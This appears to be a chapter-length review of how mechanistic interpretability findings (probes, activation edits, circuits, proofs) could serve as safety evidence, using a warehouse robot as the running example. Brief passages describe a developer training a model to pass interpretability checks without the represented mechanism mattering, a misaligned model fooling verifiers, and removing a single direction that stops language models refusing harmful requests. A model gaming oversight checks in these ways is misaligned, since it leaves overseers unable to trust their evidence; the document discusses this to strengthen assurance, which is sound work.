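In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer failed with orbits. The published transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in this format indicated that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. Linear probes on its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. In these embeddings, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. A network that represents position this poorly can hardly calculate distance, which it needs to calculate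 force.

Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and a star of fixed mass, and made three changes. First, they gave the transformer positions as continuous numbers, though using fewer tokens also improved the map. Second, they added noise to the earlier positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted orbit ended with the planet falling into the star or flying away. Third, they cut the history the transformer could use from 100 positions to two.

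The first two changes produced accurate predictions, but the transformer worked more like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the orbit, than like Newton, calculating the force. Probes read the shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the transformer's history was limited to two positions, probes read the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force. Newton's law can be applied using only the current position and the one before it, while fitting an ellipse takes many points.

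The "Keplerian" transformer predicted better because using a long history makes it less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents force less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the Newtonian variables would generalise further beyond its training data, but they did not test this.

Their evidence also stops at step 1 or 2 of the warehouse argument, because they used linear probes and no interventions. The short history may even make the force easy to find. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the force per unit of mass is approximately

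(*r*ₜ₊₁ − 2*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₋₁) / Δ*t*²,

where each *r* is now a position. A network that takes in two positions and predicts the third handles all the ingredients, so a linear probe could come close to the components of the force by adding them up. The study disproves the idea that an ordinary transformer cannot represent Newtonian force, but it leaves open whether this transformer would do better than the original when trained on a new task. For an assessor, the useful finding is that equally ordinary design decisions, such as the format of the input and the length of the history, can change which variables a network represents.

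### Rules of thumb

Othello-GPT is the best case for an internal world model, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that it computes the board by combining many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The network also has neurons that detect specific patterns of discs that make a move legal. In three of its layers, such neurons detected about three quarters of the game's 1,036 patterns almost perfectly.

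Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In one layer, the trees worked reasonably well for 913 of 2,048 neurons (*R*² above 0.7). The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect on the move that the pattern makes legal. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of that move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the pattern, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The rules therefore matter, but the effect is small, which means that the network has other ways to find legal moves.

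Commenters on the 2024 post answered its sceptical reading well. The obvious program for Othello updates the board one move at a time, in up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it must do many checks at once. One commenter compares it to an electronic circuit that adds two numbers in parallel. Each part of the circuit performs a simple local check that doesn't look like addition, but the whole circuit adds correctly. If a short description could generate the network's full list of Othello rules, the list would be an algorithm carried out in parallel. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* itself does not rule out that the network has also learned a compact algorithm.

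For safety, whether the rules cover the whole domain matters more than whether they count as an algorithm. A set of rules that misses one pattern can be right everywhere else. The 2024 post suggests, without testing it, that such a gap could explain Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves. If a robot's network detects people by rules such as "upright shape" and "moving legs", a worker kneeling to scan a box may match none of them. Engineers who find the rules can look for gaps and test those cases first.

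### Judging by behaviour or by internals

Li and colleagues define a world model by a network's internals, and they cite the street-map study as an example of the opposite approach. They note that arguments about world models often depend on whether good performance will extend beyond the test distribution. Correct answers on familiar inputs cannot show whether it will.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) object that a probe may find several descriptions of the world in the same activations without showing which one the network uses. The probe's score can also depend on how researchers describe the state, as it did when they probed Othello models for "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". And a mechanism that researchers identify on familiar data may not determine what the network does with new data.

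Interventions answer the first objection fairly well, but not the last. The street-map experiment shows why the two approaches can disagree without either being wrong. The definition by internals concerns the present state of the world, and a probe of the transformer identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But the same transformer failed half of the tests on pairs of routes, which concern everything that can follow from that state.

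An assessor who wants to know whether the robot treats the same situation consistently should use behavioural tests, which work even if nobody understands the network. These tests can reveal a fault but not its location. Internal evidence helps the assessor work out why the robot passed and whether that reason still applies in untested conditions. For example, it might show that the robot stopped because it detected a person's outline rather than the bright test vest.

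The inductive bias probe has a narrower use than the other behavioural tests because it measures what a network learns from further training, and a robot with fixed weights does not learn while operating. Poor results would be a warning to a developer who plans to retrain the network for another warehouse and reuse the old safety case, but they are not direct evidence about the version already in service.

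### Does an edit keep steering later predictions?

Some robots plan using a network that predicts what the camera will show next, takes that prediction as input, and repeats this for several seconds. An edit to the network's activations might correct the next prediction but have no effect on later ones.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RolloutFaith* on three such networks, each in three simple simulated environments. They edited the activations once, let the network continue alone for eight steps, and compared the result with an unedited run. One edit replaced the network's activations with those it would have computed from the real image. In an example from the platform game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent without the edit.

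The replacement improved later predictions in all nine combinations of network and environment, but in five of them the average benefit shrank for predictions further ahead. It also requires the real image, which a robot predicting the future does not have. Yao and colleagues therefore tested ten methods that use other examples to learn which edit to make. These were far less reliable. In 25 of 90 cases, a method that had helped on the data used to tune it made predictions worse on new data. An edit can fail under distribution shift, so engineers need to test it on scenes they did not use to design it.

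The results also suggest where to look for a lasting effect. In one network, restoring the newest imagined image to its unedited state removed most of the later effect. In another, the effect depended on a running memory, and in the third it depended on both the image and the memory. Training an edit to improve the next four predictions, rather than the current one, gave better results late in the run in six of nine cases.

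Liu and Chen's edit to a disc's velocity lasted for 12 steps. They had designed it for one moment in the sequence, but it also worked without adjustment at the two moments before and the two after. Their failed edits to position show why longer runs also need controls. The predictions passed the basic accuracy test after the intended edit, but they also passed after a random edit or no edit.

Training data mattered here, as it did for the street maps. Liu and Chen changed both components of a disc's velocity at once and had their networks predict what followed. The typical error at the end was 0.179 for networks trained only on ordinary motion, 0.130 for those also trained on changes to one component, and 0.050 for those trained on changes to both. The last group was trained on the kind of change used in the test, so its low error is weak evidence that it could handle other kinds.

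### Tests at the edge, and a check while the robot runs

An assessor should ask for a list of the scenes, edits and time spans that the engineers tested, similar to the limits Liu and Chen put on their own claim. The assessor should then compare this list with the operational domain in the safety case. Anything in the domain but not on the list is an open defeater for step 4.

The tests should concentrate on boundary conditions, including combinations of them, such as a kneeling worker in the dimmest permitted light. The engineers should report the probe and intervention results for each condition separately. If kneeling people appear in 1 per cent of the frames, a probe that misses all of them can still score 99 per cent overall.

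Two of the street-map tests would also work in a warehouse. Engineers can bring the robot to the same person by different routes and check that it brakes the same way. They can also push it off its planned path to see whether it still stops. If the robot stops for a kneeling worker, but editing its representation of "person in the path" no longer affects its motors in that scene, something else is making it stop. The robot may be safe there, but the safety case can't use the representation to explain why.

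No list of tests will include everything that happens in a warehouse, so the robot also needs a runtime check for inputs outside the domain. For known limits this can be simple. A light meter can detect that an aisle is too dark, and the robot can slow down or stop. For unforeseen inputs, engineers can measure how unusual the network's activations *h* are compared with those from the tests:

*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

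Here *μ* is the average of the activations in the tests, and Σ describes how they vary together. The robot slows down when *D* exceeds a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that one familiar frame in 1,000 exceeds it, a robot whose camera takes 10 frames a second will have a false alarm about every 100 seconds. They could reduce false alarms by waiting for three frames in a row above the threshold, but that adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 0.4 metres.

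Like a guard that reads the activations, this check depends on what the network represents, so *D* may stay small when the network cannot represent the person in front of the robot. The robot also needs a sensor that does not depend on the network, such as a laser scanner that triggers the brakes for any object in the way. Engineers can estimate how much the activation check adds by leaving one condition, such as kneeling, out of the data for *μ* and Σ, then measuring how often the check flags a kneeling worker while the robot still has room to stop.

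## What standard of proof should a mechanistic finding meet?

The warehouse engineers now have probe scores, edits with controls, and a list of the conditions they tested. An assessor must decide whether this is enough, preferably using a standard that neither side invented for this case. Published standards for self-driving cars already specify what safety evidence must contain, so they are a sensible place to start.

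### Evidence of the right type

*Output Type Before Quality*, by Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026), works out what kinds of explanation four such publications demand. One is AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues that includes the pedestrian detector. The other three come from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

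Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness in the AI, the weakness produces an error, and the error spreads through the system. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis to identify the weaknesses and errors in this chain. For the robot, the chain might run from dim light, to a network that fails to represent a kneeling worker, to motors that keep turning. Researchers on self-driving cars most often explain a model with SHAP, which ranks inputs by how much each contributed to the output. Even a perfect ranking does not show how one event leads to the next, so it does not provide the chain described in the standard.

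From clauses like these, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria and spread them over seven stages in a system's life. They then scored six explanation methods. A method gets 2 points if its type of output meets a criterion, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain of causes, a measured effect size, control for other factors that could explain the link, and a list of triggering conditions. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of arrows with an equation for each variable, gets all 8 points. The best non-causal method, which describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, gets 3. The gap is

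(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%.

They call causal methods necessary at any stage where those methods lead the alternatives by at least 30 per cent. The lead is 50 per cent for data management and incident investigation, but there is none at the other four stages. For monitoring a car while it drives, for example, a driving model's written reasons score as well as a causal model.

These verdicts depend on how one interprets the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues use "causal" in a strict technical sense and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, though they plan to have outside raters repeat it.

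Their main caveat is that the scores rate only the type of evidence, so a causal model gets full marks for including causal arrows even if those arrows are wrong. This mattered in their own trial, where they disturbed the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, including fog and rain, and measured how a driving model's planned path changed. A plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven disturbances shifted the path, but the causal model they fitted linked only three of them to the path, or four under a looser statistical test. When they tried to diagnose the cause of a failure from its downstream effects, they were right in 30.4 per cent of cases, slightly below the 30.8 per cent they would have scored by always naming the most common cause.

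They class the plain comparison as correlational, which seems harsh because they added the disturbances themselves. Comparing clips with and without the disturbances is therefore an experiment on the model's input.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The strict sense of "causal" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of question. From lowest to highest, they are association (whether A and B go together), intervention (whether changing A changes B), and counterfactual (whether, in a particular case, B would have been different if A had been). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on network internals. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one.

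Joshi and colleagues place probes at the level of association, and edits that remove or swap activations at the level of intervention. Their running example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe on one layer predicts the refusals, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If an edit changes the refusals, researchers may say that it does so under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new attempts to trick the model.

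Priyadershi and colleagues score neither probes nor activation edits, but their rule is easy to extend to both. A probe on the robot would score nothing for showing a causal chain, because its output is only "person" or "no person". It would do better in runtime monitoring, where the criteria require a signal that is available while the system runs. An edit shows one causal link, from the representation to the motors, and the size of the effect. But the chain has to begin with a triggering condition, such as dim light. The engineers could add the missing link by dimming the lights and measuring the effect on the representation.

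If the robot hits a kneeling worker, investigators will ask whether it would have stopped had it represented her. Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims like this remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unlike with most things they study, investigators can replay the recorded frame exactly, write "person in the path" into the network's activations, and see whether the motors stop. But they cannot tell from the replay whether their edit matches the state the network would have been in if it had represented her.

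### A pilot for outside verifiers

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, turn these kinds of evidence into a procedure. They want the organisations that already test frontier models for developers to check internal evidence as well, and they specify a pilot in six parts:

1. **A decidable claim.** The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier must be able to decide whether this is true on test examples that the verifier controls.
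2. **Three lines of evidence.** A probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. An intervention identifies components whose removal makes the behaviour fail. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction or the components emerged during that training.
3. **Thresholds fixed in advance.** The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, a figure based on published results for deception probes. The intervention needs an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the comparison needs a positive change. The two sides may agree on stricter thresholds but not on looser ones.
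4. **Secure reproduction.** The verifier repeats each result inside protected hardware that keeps the weights sealed.
5. **A compute budget.** The two sides fix it beforehand, for example at one day on an H100 chip. This stops the verifier from searching until something fails.
6. **Publication.** The verifier publishes the outcome, including any failure to reproduce a result.

Seth and Sankarapu do not report running the pilot. They think protected hardware can support probes and smaller interventions on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but cannot yet support the full set of tests on models above 405 billion.

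An intervention can meet the second threshold while barely changing the model's behaviour. If a chatbot's refusal rate varies between batches of prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an intervention that lowers the rate from 98 to 95 per cent passes. A threshold set in percentage points would be safer.

Seth and Sankarapu raise the strongest objection to their own pilot. A verifier may reproduce a probe's score, or even an intervention, even if neither involves the part of the computation that keeps the model safe. The pilot would then give weak assurance "a veneer of causal explanation". A developer could also train a model to have a tidy representation that passes the test but has no effect when the model is used. They reply that no single line of evidence is decisive, and that agreement among three lines is harder to get by accident or to fake.

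This reply works only if the three lines of evidence can fail independently. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of misleading the verifier, all three would do so together one time in a thousand. But all three may rest on the same prompts. If every dangerous prompt names a pathogen, the probe may detect the names, the intervention may remove the components that process them, and safety training may have strengthened both. If the chance of such a shared flaw is 5 per cent, adding more evidence with the same flaw will not bring the risk below 5 per cent.

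The pilot also doesn't link its first two lines. It doesn't require anyone to edit the direction that the probe reads, and Xun found that editing such directions often has no more effect than a random edit. The third line could even rule out good evidence, because a robot's network may have learned to represent people long before its safety training without being any less safe as a result.

Seth and Sankarapu say regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove if pilots cannot make internal evidence reproducible to the required level. They would also substantially revise their position if pilots showed that the three lines are no better than good behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from a sophisticated misaligned one. Until someone runs the pilot, its main value is that it would make this comparison possible.

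### When several explanations fit

In 2023 and 2024, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later established that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the two to be compared. An assessor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had little reason to doubt it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) uses this case to argue for shared auditing standards.

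There is evidence that this problem is general. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in more than one way, such as by computing "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates.

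They also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms and searching the network for places where swapping activations had exactly the effect that an algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. So interventions can have exactly the predicted effects without singling out one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for large models that do many things. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests pre-trained language models and often finds rival explanations for answers that the model is unsure of, but fewer for confident answers. This is somewhat reassuring,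 but a robot is most likely to be unsure in the scenes that worry an assessor, such as a kneeling worker in poor light.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that its algorithm, given enough time, finds a smallest circuit with a chosen property, but there may be several circuits of that size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A alone explains the output perfectly, and so does B. Researchers can rule out both explanations by switching off one unit at a time in the full network. With A off, the output is still correct, which would not happen if it depended on A alone. Switching off B rules out the other explanation in the same way, leaving only the one that includes both units.

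An assessor does not always need to know which explanation is true. As Méloux and colleagues point out, an explanation may be good enough if it allows people to predict and control the system. For a safety case, the difference between rival explanations matters only if they predict different behaviour somewhere in the operational domain. Suppose one team concludes that the robot detects upright shapes, and another that it detects moving legs. Both expect it to brake for someone walking down the aisle, so even a thousand tests with walkers would not favour either explanation. A test with a person standing still would favour one, because only the first team expects the robot to brake. If the robot brakes for everyone in every kind of scene where the teams' predictions differ, the assessor can leave the dispute to the researchers.

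### Would a second analyst agree?

Rival explanations become a practical problem when a company has to file one with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's "general logic". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 small and the familiar task with Mary and John to test whether two competent analysts would file the same description. Mahale varied seven choices that analysts make when searching for a circuit, always using settings from published work, and had a program turn each circuit into a standard statement about its size and location.

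The search produced a circuit in 7,561 of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The commonest statement, covering 41.1 per cent of the results, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next commonest, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Mahale proposes that a finding is fit to file only if

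*π*\* ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *π*\* is the share of defensible analyses that give the commonest statement and *α* is the tolerance for disagreement. Even with a generous *α* of 0.2, four fifths of the analyses would have to agree.

Part of the disagreement came from circuit size, but when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they were in, the statements still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs. Two circuits in Mahale's data agreed about which examples they got right hardly more often than expected by chance, which counts against the defence that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. By Mahale's account, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does report a case of interchangeable circuits.

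The study covers one small model and one task. Its criterion also treats every published setting as equally good, so a different result from a poor setting counts as disagreement, even though a standards body would exclude that setting. Mahale's study also does not show how stable claims such as "this edit makes the robot brake" are. A safety case for the robot would need a claim of that kind, and would seldom need to identify which layers detect people.

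Mahale fixed the analysis and the pass marks before running the main experiment, and also drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. This practice, called pre-registration, matters in this field because engineers can try so many things on a network. If they test 20 edits that do nothing, each with a 5 per cent chance of seeming to work, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A reader who sees only the edit that seemed to work cannot tell that the engineers tried the others.

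Replication catches a different kind of error. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports pre-registered interventions on the language model Mamba-2. The researchers repeated 102 of the tests on a second collection of texts and downgraded one finding because it held only for the first. A replication should use new examples, even if they seem equivalent to the old ones, because *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping one set of examples of a concept for another can lead to a substantially different circuit. Liu and Chen, who edited the velocity of simulated discs, went further and repeated their experiment on newly trained networks.

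### How many interventions are enough?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many experiments a claim about a network's internals needs. They start from the network most like the real one for which the claim would be false. Let *D* be the information that each trial gives, on average, for telling the two apart, and let *α* be the accepted risk of confirming a false claim. Any method that is certain to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least

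ln(1/*α*) / *D*

trials. If *D* is zero, no amount of testing will do. He and colleagues built two networks with identical outputs at a chosen delay, one with feedback connections and one without. No number of tests of those outputs could tell them apart, but readings from one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The formula can be applied to the robot's edits. Suppose that writing "person in the path" into the activations really makes the robot brake in 98 per cent of scenes, and the engineers want to confirm that the rate is above 95 per cent with *α* = 0.05. For a success rate *p* and a threshold *τ*,

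*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*τ*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *τ*)),

which is about 0.0121 here, so they need at least 247 scenes on average. If the threshold is 97 per cent, the minimum rises to about 1,540. He and colleagues' own tests on circuits took between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum.

The usual practice is to measure a success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. When He and colleagues did this with claims that were false by half a percentage point, they confirmed them 38 per cent of the time using batches of 100 prompts, and still did so 16 per cent of the time using batches of 2,000. Their own method never confirmed such a claim in 3,600 attempts on language models.

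They then used the method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the first live test, they registered each claim and a predicted range for the amount of testing it would need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set of components is enough to carry the answer to a task, and the amount of testing fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them. They also confirmed, with no more than 200 live tests per model, that removing a single direction from the activations stops five models from refusing most harmful requests.

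The wording of these claims avoids much of the identifiability problem. "Some set of two components is enough" stays true even if ten other sets would also do. "No smaller set is enough" is much harder to establish, because researchers have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single components took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. Engineers would need the same kind of exhaustive search to claim that nothing else in the network can override the robot's braking.

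### Proofs

All these methods sample the network's behaviour, whereas a proof could cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) derives such proofs for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's average accuracy over all possible inputs.

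The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) inputs. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but needs about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number grows rapidly for longer lists. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. A network gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of one in the number, so the largest number dominates, and then copies that number to the output. The shorter proof uses this explanation for the parts of the network it covers, assumes that the other parts reduce accuracy as much as possible, and counts the inputs on which the network must still be right.

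A proof that used only a little of this understanding took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy. Proofs that used all of it took about 2²¹ operations, but the best guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The networks' actual accuracy had not changed, so the lower guarantee reflects what the description leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can therefore use such proofs to grade an explanation from any source. A vague or wrong explanation gives either a weak guarantee or a very long proof.

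*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to a harder mathematical task. It replaces the network with an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. For example, if the right answer scores 5 higher than every wrong answer in the idealised version, and that lead can differ by at most 3 in the real network, then the real network must also give the right answer. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

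The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors compound in the worst case. If each layer could double an error, an error of 0.001 would exceed 1,000 after 20 layers. Errors tend not to compound like this in practice, but a proof has to show why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical rather than worst-case errors. Another obstacle is that the proofs are written by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need for this with crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many rarely active features. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder.

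Better automated provers might help write proofs, but a valid proof can still mislead. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that explores a game, builds an explicit model of its rules, and proves the minimum cost of winning. It writes the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. All six runs produced proofs that passed the checker, but before the system received feedback, only four gave the game's true minimum cost. The proofs from the other two were valid for an incorrect model of the game.

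A proof about a network can use its actual weights, so the main danger is in how the proof describes the inputs. Nobody can define every image of a worker kneeling in an aisle the way mathematicians can define every list of four numbers. A proof that the robot brakes for such workers would need a model of what they look like, and it would not cover anyone the model left out.

### What the warehouse engineers could meet now

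A proof is therefore out of reach for the robot, and a unique explanation is unnecessary as long as the rivals agree throughout the operational domain. But the engineers could already register a claim about their edits, with a threshold and a number of scenes to match. They could then ask a second team to repeat the test with its own scenes and settings. These are reasonable minimum requirements, because small research groups already meet most of them. No finding about a world representation has yet met the more demanding standards:

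| Standard | What it demands | Has a finding about a world representation met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right type of evidence | A causal chain from triggering condition to hazard, with effect sizes | In part. Edits to Othello-GPT's board supply one link, from the representation to the output |
| Intervention, not just association | An edit that changes the output as its content predicts | Yes, for Othello-GPT's board and for the velocity of simulated discs |
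| Pass marks fixed in advance, then replication | Success on criteria set beforehand, repeated on new data or new networks | Yes, for the velocity edits, but only in a small simulation |
| Six-part pilot | Three lines of evidence that an outside verifier reproduces | No. The pilot is still a proposal |
| Agreement between analysts | The same statement from at least 80% of defensible analyses | Not shown. Circuits in GPT-2 small failed this test |
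| Statistical certificate | Enough interventions to keep the risk of a false claim below a set level | Not shown. The certificates for language models concern circuits and refusal |
| Unique explanation | Evidence that rules out every rival | No, and most safety claims do not need it |
| Machine-checkable bound | A proof of minimum performance over all inputs | No. The proofs cover small mathematical tasks |

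## How much confidence can such a finding add?

Even if the warehouse engineers meet those minimum requirements and a second team gets the same result, the assessor still has to decide how much this should change opinions of the robot. One way is to express confidence in a claim as a probability and work out how much the evidence should raise or lower that probability.

Take the claim that the robot will stop for a person in its path throughout the operational domain. The assessor starts undecided, with even odds that this is true. The finding is that writing "person in the path" into the activations makes the robot brake, while the control edits do not. Suppose the engineers would get this result with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

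odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(finding | claim true) / *P*(finding | claim false).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The same finding would raise a sceptic's confidence only from 0.1 to 0.25.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn that high confidence after seeing the evidence may only reflect high confidence beforehand. A software-testing example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates this. In their model, correct software passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and faulty software 33 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is again about 3. Their other assumptions imply that the software was already 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, and a pass raises this to 99.5 per cent.

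They then add a check that the specification is easy to test against. This cuts the share of faulty software that passes to 13 per cent and raises the likelihood ratio to about 7.5. Correct software nearly always passed already, so almost all the improvement comes from catching more faulty software. The robot's engineers, too, have most to gain by lowering the 0.3.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their inputs were "plucked from the air". The 0.9 and 0.3 are also only illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured such numbers for probes or edits. To measure them, researchers would need many networks already known to be sound or faulty, and would count how often each kind produced the finding. A small sample would leave the likelihood ratio very uncertain. If 6 of 20 faulty networks produced the finding, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12 to 54 per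 cent. Even if the 0.9 were exactly right, the likelihood ratio would range from about 1.7 to 7.6 across that interval.

### When a second finding helps

A second finding of equal strength multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, and raises confidence to 0.9. But this requires the two findings to be independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one result would not help us predict the other. If the second finding merely repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 0.75.

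Most pairs of findings fall in between, because they can miss the same fault. Suppose three quarters of the assessor's doubt comes from the possibility that the network doesn't use its representation of people, and the other quarter from the possibility that it uses the representation but doesn't form it for kneeling workers. Edits on scenes with standing people would succeed with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, a weighted average of 0.3. After the edits succeed, confidence in the claim is 0.75, as before, but kneeling workers now account for three quarters of the remaining doubt.

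If the engineers repeat the edits on new scenes of standing people, confidence rises only to 0.79. Instead, they could use scenes with kneeling workers, erase "person in the path" and check that the robot no longer brakes. If this test succeeds with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 under either fault, a success raises confidence to 0.96.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a general rule for this. If *C* is the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two findings, then adding *E*₂ multiplies confidence in the claim by

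*P*(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

The second finding therefore helps most if it is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when the claim is false. In the example, the assessor would give the repeat on standing people a 0.85 probability of success and the test on kneeling workers a 0.7 probability. Success on the kneeling workers adds more confidence because it is less predictable.

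Probes and edits built on the same data are partly dependent, because a flaw in the data can mislead both. Engineers often take the direction for an edit from a probe, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board. If everyone in the training footage wore a bright vest, the probe may detect vests instead of people, and the edit may add the representation of a vest to the activations. The robot would then brake, because it also learned to brake for vests. Both findings would look right, but the robot could still hit a visitor in a dark coat. Even with separate footage, a labelling mistake common to both sets could mislead both methods.

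They are not completely dependent, however. Xun's results on the Pythia models show that a working probe does not guarantee that the edit will work, so a successful edit adds some confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the overlap can matter by treating each line of evidence as removing a share of the reasons to doubt a claim. Two lines that each remove 49 per cent will together remove 49 per cent if they address the same reasons, 74 per cent if they are independent, and 98 per cent if they address entirely different ones. An assessor who doesn't know which applies can try all three and see whether the decision changes. The pilot with three lines of evidence would need the same check.

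The calculation so far has applied the finding to the whole claim, but in a safety case a successful edit would support only step 3 of the warehouse argument, and the other five steps must hold as well. Overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each step, given that the earlier ones hold. If confidence in each of the other five steps is 95 per cent, raising step 3 from 75 to 90 per cent raises overall confidence from 58 to 70 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the engineers would need about 99.1 per cent in every step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports the same difficulty with part of a safety case about cyberattacks, where 95 per cent overall required 99.3 per cent in each of seven components.

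### What testing shows by itself

The engineers can also learn a good deal without looking inside the network. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials with a dummy in the robot's path, and it stops every time. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. That is about 5 per cent when *q* is 0.1 per cent, and lower when *q* is higher. The engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent.

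A failure rate of 0.1 per cent may not be safe enough. If people step into the robot's path 200 times a day, that rate means a failure every five days on average. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

As with aircraft, the bound holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test setup must reproduce the real environment accurately.

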